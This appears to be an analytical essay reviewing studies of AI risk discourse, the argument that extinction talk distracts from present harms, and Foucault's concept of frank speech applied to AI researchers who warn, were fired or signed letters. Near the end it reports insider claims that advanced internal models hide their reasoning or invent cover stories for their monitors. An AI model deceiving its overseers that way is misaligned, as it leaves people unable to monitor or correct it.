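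The texts also disagree about who should be in charge. The companies' documents and the two essays present AI companies as the technology's stewards. MIRI favors governments, Andreessen favors entrepreneurs, and DAIR favors communities and the researchers who work with them. The finding about companies is the best supported, since two separate studies reached it from different documents.

The studies conflict on one question of fact. Bareis and colleagues write that ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen acknowledges no risks in his manifesto, and Pérez-Urbina reports that Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. Bareis and colleagues seem to have treated accelerationists and their opponents as allies.

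The studies also differ in what they judge and on what grounds.

| Study | Whose texts it examines | What it judges | Grounds for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues | AI companies | Companies claim authority over safety and avoid accountability | A view of safety that includes fairness and outside control |
| *The Compulsory Imaginary* | Two chief executives | Companies define the future without answering to the public; it doesn't say their predictions are wrong | Democratic accountability |
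| Pérez-Urbina | Executives and investors | Their trust in technology is often excessive | Earlier critics of technology |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | One text each from those who warn, those who build and those who criticize | All three are too certain about the future | Pragmatism, which judges ideas by their practical results |
| Bareis and colleagues | Academics, mostly those who warn | Existential risk is too implausible to be a priority | Gaps in the papers and arguments by sceptics |

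We can decide whether a company should answer to the public without knowing how dangerous its models are. But to judge whether people trust a technology too much, we need to know whether it can do what they trust it to do, and we can't call a danger implausible without knowing how strong the evidence for it is. An analysis of texts can't supply those facts about AI. Pragmatism is also not entirely neutral between risks. Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to concentrate on observable outcomes, which suits biased hiring software much better than extinction, since nobody could observe an extinction and then correct the policy.

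Habermas's theory of communication allows critics to judge more openly. He held that anyone who makes a serious assertion implicitly claims that it is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by shared norms. A critic can test warnings about AI against all three standards. But testing whether the warnings are true raises the question of whether machines can become more capable than people, and testing whether they are sincere depends on what executives privately believe.

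The critics of AI risk talk have received the least scrutiny. Three of the five studies are about builders. Bareis and colleagues' review, Ahmed and colleagues' work on AI safety's institutions, and the study of LessWrong posts are mainly about people who warn of AI risk. Only Oldenburg and Papyshev examine critics' assumptions as they do those of other groups. For example, Bareis and colleagues' checklist for reading papers on existential risk covers whether the authors have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI's development, but not whether sceptics have an interest in drawing attention elsewhere. Scholars could correct this fairly easily by applying the same codes to critics' papers, preferably without knowing who wrote them.

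### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Several of these authors suspect that AI risk talk narrows policy. *The Compulsory Imaginary* argues that the two essays make other futures hard to imagine by leaving them out, but it offers no evidence about readers. Researchers could test for narrowing by comparing the proposals that legislators discussed before and after such essays became well known. Talk of extinction may even have widened the range of policies that people consider, since MIRI has proposed an international halt to AI development, an option that neither executive's essay includes.

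A more common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Bareis and colleagues say that resources spent on one future are "inevitably" unavailable for other problems, though they don't measure this. The claim would be true if resources were fixed, but legislators can hold more hearings and donors can give more money. Pérez-Urbina notes that media attention to bias, misinformation and lost jobs also grew during 2023, the year of the extinction statement.

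Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the complaint from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it leads technology executives to dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it leads companies to centre public discussion on future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.
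2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts people from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute a premise. Swoboda and colleagues begin with the effect on investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading, but they see no evidence that the talk caused the rise. They think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both, and add that some of the money could go towards solving present problems. On the second effect, they note that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the extinction statement as well as the executives.

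One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but readers can check the argument themselves. It is good, though the warnings could still have played a smaller part alongside ChatGPT's success. The claim about self-regulation has another weakness, because many people who warn of extinction want binding law. Bareis and colleagues describe SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have required companies to test their models and made them legally liable, but the governor vetoed it.

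Experiments can test the claim about attention more directly. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people different headlines about AI and then asked about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that worrying about one makes ordinary readers worry less about the other. It is weaker evidence about legislators, whose time is scarcer, or about the effect of years of headlines.

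Silva counted conference papers and found that ethics kept its share while safety grew. This is some evidence that safety isn't simply taking researchers away from ethics, though ethics' share might have grown if safety had not.

An experiment with legislators would be more informative. A parliament's research service could randomly assign members' offices to receive a briefing on extinction from AI, a briefing on AI's present harms, a briefing on an unrelated danger such as antibiotic resistance, or no briefing. Over the following year, researchers would count the questions, amendments and hours of staff time that each office devoted to problems like biased hiring software. If offices that read about extinction did less of this work than all the others, that would support the complaint well. If offices that read about antibiotic resistance did equally little, the effect would come from alarming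 subjects in general, not extinction in particular. The researchers should not ask members to divide a fixed number of points between present and future harms, because any points given to one would have to be taken from the other.

A single briefing might be too weak to have any effect, so researchers should also look at what legislators do after unexpected news, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation. Researchers would have to avoid weeks when a company released an important new model, since the release could affect both kinds of concern.

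Even if attention did move, calling this a distraction assumes that it moved to something less important. A doctor who leaves a patient with a sprained ankle to treat a heart attack hasn't been distracted. The distraction argument therefore depends on whether AI might cause human extinction, so critics who use it can't set that question aside.

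## Risky truth-telling by AI researchers

The people who know most about the dangers of a new AI model often work for the company building it, and they may lose their jobs if they talk about them. Foucault's 1983 Berkeley lectures on parrhesia were about speakers in this position. The Greek word comes from *pan*, "everything", and *rhema*, "that which is said", and it first appears in the tragedies of Euripides in the fifth century BC.

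### Five marks of frank speech

In *Discourse and Truth*, Foucault (1983) gave parrhesia five marks:

- Frankness: speakers say everything they have in mind, as directly as they can, and make it clear that the opinion is their own.
- Truth: they believe what they say, and it is true.
- Danger: they take a risk by speaking. It need not be a risk of death, since someone who tells a friend that he is behaving badly may only lose the friendship.
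- Criticism: they criticize someone more powerful, or confess a fault to someone more powerful, and the danger comes from that person's anger.
- Duty: they are free to keep silent but feel obliged to speak.

A philosopher who tells a tyrant that tyranny is unjust meets all five criteria for parrhesia. A grammar teacher who tells children the truth does not, because teaching grammar is safe. Foucault also excluded a defendant who honestly says something incriminating at a trial, because the danger doesn't come from having angered the listener. A king generally can't use parrhesia, because he risks nothing.

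The second mark requires more than sincerity, because Foucault said that in parrhesia there is always "an exact coincidence between belief and truth". The Greeks could assume this because they treated certain moral qualities as proof that a person had access to the truth. Foucault thought parrhesia in this sense could no longer occur, since modern people want evidence. For living speakers, we therefore have to ask separately whether they believe what they say and whether they are right.

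Ross notes in *Why is ‘speaking the truth’ fearless?* that this respect for truth seems irreconcilable with Foucault's work of the 1970s, which treated truth as tied to power. The conflict is less serious on the candidate reading of that work, which allows that a person can tell a tyrant something true.

Foucault contrasted parrhesia with rhetoric, which teaches people to persuade an audience regardless of what the speaker believes. The line between them is not always clear, since the Roman teacher Quintilian listed frank speech among the figures of rhetoric, as a natural exclamation that stirs an audience's emotions. A speaker can also fake such frankness, for example by announcing that he is about to be blunt.

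In his 1984 lectures in Paris, Foucault also contrasted parrhesia, or risky truth-telling, with other ways of telling the truth. Harcourt explains in *Introducing The Courage of Truth* that a prophet speaks for somebody else, usually a god, and often in riddles, while a teacher or technician passes on knowledge without taking a risk. "Everyone knows", Foucault told his audience, "that you do not need courage to teach." He thought that modern parrhesia survives only in combination with other kinds of speech, as when scientists criticize powerful institutions. Warnings about AI also combine kinds of speech. An engineer who describes a test result speaks as a technician, but may also need courage if the result embarrasses the company. A forecast of extinction is closer to prophecy, although forecasters speak in their own names.

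### When the powerful agree to listen

In Euripides' *The Bacchae*, a herdsman brings bad news to King Pentheus and asks whether he may speak freely. Pentheus promises not to punish him. Foucault called this a "parrhesiastic contract", in which a powerful person who lacks the truth promises not to punish a powerless person for telling it. The contract is only a moral obligation, so nothing but self-control stops Pentheus from breaking it.

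The listener takes a risk too. In *Electra*, Clytemnestra promises that her daughter may speak without fear. She keeps her word, and her children kill her a few minutes later. Vandekerckhove and Langenberg (2012) argue in *Can we organize courage?* that frank speech inside an organization requires courage from the hearer as well as the speaker, because a manager who takes a complaint seriously may have to act on it or pass it upwards.

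Greek historians judged kings partly by how they treated honest advisers. We can judge AI companies the same way, as long as we remember that a company can treat its critics badly even when they are wrong.

### Five cases

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety before its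 near-term interests. In a letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

The two accounts differ over why the researchers lost their jobs. If OpenAI fired them because it disliked what METR was learning, their messages to METR were dangerous in Foucault's sense. If it would have fired anyone who shared such material that way, the researchers were more like the defendant at the trial. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policy to tell which is true, and would also need to know how OpenAI has treated staff who broke the policy without embarrassing anyone.

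Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups is easier to judge. In it, they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. They were openly criticizing a powerful company, but they had already lost their jobs, so they had less to risk.

Timnit Gebru took her risk while she was still employed. In December 2020 she co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had written a paper with colleagues about the dangers of large language models, including bias and environmental harm. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. She also emailed colleagues to criticize the company's treatment of women and minorities. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, while Gebru says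 it fired her. Google also said the paper had ignored relevant research.

Gebru took the risk that Foucault's concept of parrhesia requires when she challenged managers who could end her employment. Whether she resigned, which people still dispute, hardly affects whether the concept applies. Her case also shows that parrhesia can be practiced by people who don't fear extinction from AI, since she has become one of the best-known critics of that fear.

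In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. Six signed anonymously, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked for an AI company. We would expect this pattern if current employees feared retaliation, as the letter says some did.

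A group letter makes it harder for an employer to single anyone out, but it also makes each signer's opinion less clear. The 2024 letter lists dangers ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. A reader can't tell which of these worried Nanda most, or whether he thought extinction likely.

The employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 were harder still to identify. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Others feared that executives would choose profits over safety. They may have been frank with Mills, but Foucault's speaker also tells the audience, in effect, "I am the one who thinks this." Anonymity also reduces the danger, though a company could still dismiss any employee it identified. Some of Mills's sources worked outside the two companies and presumably risked less.

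Chief executives have the opposite problem, because everyone knows who they are but they have little to fear from their own staff. Mills reports that Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and that Amodei repeated his call for a slower pace when Anthropic went public. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Amodei, his own chief executive. That source makes the employee's warning sound less like brave dissent than it otherwise would.

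But executives aren't powerful in every relationship. If Amodei tells a president that he is wrong to play down the need for oversight, Amodei is criticizing someone who can harm his company. He may also lose money by alarming shareholders.

| Case | Frankness | Belief | Danger | Criticism of the more powerful | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Met in their letter | Probably met | They lost their jobs, but the reason is disputed | Met in their letter; disputed for the messages to METR | They appeal to safety; OpenAI says they broke its rules |
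| Gebru | Met | Probably met | Met | Met | Probably met |
| The 2024 letter | Partly met: a joint text, with six names missing | Probably met | Met for some, reduced by anonymity | Met, though it accuses no single company | Probably met |
| Employees who spoke to Axios | Partly met: no names | Hard to judge | Reduced by anonymity | Met by those who criticized executives | Unknown |
| Chief executives | Disputed | Disputed | Mostly missed | Missed towards staff, possible towards governments | Claimed |

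### How employers contest a speaker's standing

An employer can answer a critic without discussing the criticism. Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch (2016), in *Whistleblowing, Parrhesia and the Contestation of Truth in the Workplace*, studied Guido Strack, a section leader at the European Union's publications office. A contractor had failed to deliver the agreed work, and Strack's superiors changed the contract in its favour instead of imposing penalties. Strack estimated the loss at 4 million euros. He confronted his superiors and told them their actions were unacceptable and illegal. By his account, his boss replied that this was politics and told him to keep out of it. Soon he stopped hearing about meetings, and his team had to work apart from the rest of the department.

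In July 2002 Strack sent the same complaint to the EU's anti-fraud office, with 101 pages of documents. A decision made that April required officials to report suspected fraud and promised them protection. The office closed the case in 2004, having found "nothing more than commercial decisions in the context of a difficult contract". Its own supervisory committee thought the investigation unsatisfactory. In 2005 the EU made Strack retire at 40.

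Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch treat Strack's confrontation with his boss as parrhesia and his report to the anti-fraud office as "institutionalized critique", which follows a procedure set in advance. His boss shifted the discussion to what was and wasn't Strack's business, and the office redescribed the events as ordinary commerce. Neither denied the change to the contract. The study relies on documents and an interview with Strack. It doesn't include interviews with his superiors, and it deliberately doesn't judge whether he was right. It can therefore show how an organization deflects complaints, but not how often those complaints are justified.

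Employers also brand critics as unreliable or troublemakers. Kenny, Fotaki and Scriver (2018), in *Mental Heath as a Weapon*, examine cases in which employers use a whistleblower's mental health against them. Retaliation makes some people anxious or depressed, and the employer can then cite their condition as a reason to doubt what they disclosed. The dates are worth checking, because a depression that began after the disclosure can't have caused it.

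Vandekerckhove and Langenberg describe a subtler change. They think frank speech depends on "me saying this", the speaker and the message together. Once a procedure takes over, people examine the message alone, or they ask whether the speaker used the right forum and had the standing to speak. OpenAI's public explanation similarly focused on how the three researchers had handled information, and did not address whether outside monitors were getting the access the company had promised.

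OpenAI may still have had good reason to ask about procedure. A document about a model's weaknesses could help somebody attack it, so a company needs rules about who may share one. An employee can be right about the danger and still have broken a reasonable rule, so whether the warning was correct and whether the employee followed procedure are separate questions.

### Whether legal protection ends parrhesia

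Athens had no law to protect frank speakers from retaliation, but California now has one for some AI workers. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An AI developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, or punish them for doing so. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections don't extend to most other employees, or to reports made to journalists. The law doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients either, so it would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR.

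SB 53 addresses one complaint in the 2024 letter, that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts while many dangers from AI are still legal. The signers also asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by blocking money they had already earned. They wanted to be free to disclose confidential information about risks publicly when other processes had failed. In return, they agreed to protect trade secrets and to use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. These terms amount to a written parrhesiastic contract that sets obligations for both sides.

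If such a contract worked perfectly, speaking would no longer be dangerous, and so by Foucault's definition it would no longer be parrhesia. Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch have a similar worry that official channels can absorb criticism without changing the organization, and may even discourage people from speaking in any other way. Strack's report to the anti-fraud office supports the first point. But he also had a written promise and still lost his career, which shows that legal protection makes the pact explicit without guaranteeing that the employer will keep it.

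Even if the law did end parrhesia, the public would lose little, because it needs the information more than it needs heroes. *Whistleblower Subjectivities* (2020) criticizes treating whistleblowers as extraordinary heroes rather than as people who need practical and material help. For someone who has just left an AI company, that help might be a lawyer and an income.

Legal protection does make it harder for listeners to judge sincerity, because we can infer that a speaker probably means what they say only when speaking is risky. But that risk also skews the sample towards people who are unusually alarmed or unusually brave, or who own enough company shares not to need the job. With better protection, more of the cautious employees would speak, and somebody would have to investigate a larger number of weak complaints.

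### When brave speakers are wrong

Foucault found the central difficulty with parrhesia in Euripides' *Orestes*, a play of 408 BC in which an assembly debates whether to execute Orestes for killing his mother. A loud, ignorant man wants him stoned to death. A farmer who works his own land and rarely comes to the marketplace wants him acquitted. Both speak frankly. Euripides had presented parrhesia as simply good in *Ion*, about ten years earlier. Foucault argued that by the time of *Orestes*, courage and frankness were no longer enough. He said a speaker also needed *mathesis*, meaning learning or experience, and democracy had no way to determine who had it.

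Euripides' preference for the farmer was political. Foucault matched the loud speaker with Cleophon, who led the party that wanted to continue the war with Sparta, and the farmer with Theramenes, who wanted to reserve the main political rights for landowners. He also pointed out that most surviving complaints about free speech in Athens come from writers who distrusted democracy. A demand that only competent people speak about AI deserves the same suspicion, since alignment researchers and their critics may each define competence as the kind of work they do.

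The orator Isocrates thought that bad speakers told the Athenians what they wanted to hear, while an honest one was willing to oppose them. Willingness to oppose an audience is a decent test for flattery, but false claims can be unwelcome too. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is good evidence that he meant it when he put the chance of extinction at 10%. If a colleague resigned in protest at exaggerated fears, that would be equally good evidence of sincerity, even though the two couldn't both be right.

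Courage isn't perfect evidence of sincerity. Some people who leave an AI company in protest gain fame, donations or a job with one of its critics, so we have to weigh these rewards against the risk. Confident people may also find it easier to speak out, and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Foucault never found a Greek text in which a frank speaker doubted that he knew the truth.

In Plato's *Laches*, two fathers want a good teacher for their sons but feel too poorly educated to choose one. They consult two famous generals, who disagree. All four then turn to Socrates, who makes people account for how they live. We could ask the same of an executive who warns about AI while building it. The answer might show whether the executive is sincere, but a sincere person can still misjudge the danger.

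Listeners do better if they separate a frank speaker's reports from their predictions. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people who monitor them. This claim is about past tests, so an employee who ran them is a good witness, and an outside evaluator could check the records. To judge the prediction that smarter models will trick us successfully, we need the researcher's argument, and it would help to know how the same person's earlier predictions turned out.

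Mills also reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Two dozen sources can't show how common this belief is at companies with thousands of employees, because those who aren't worried have little reason to call a reporter. An outside body could survey a random sample of staff at both companies and guarantee anonymity. It should ask whether colleagues exaggerate the danger as well as whether executives neglect it, since employees surrounded by worried colleagues might find the first opinion harder to admit.
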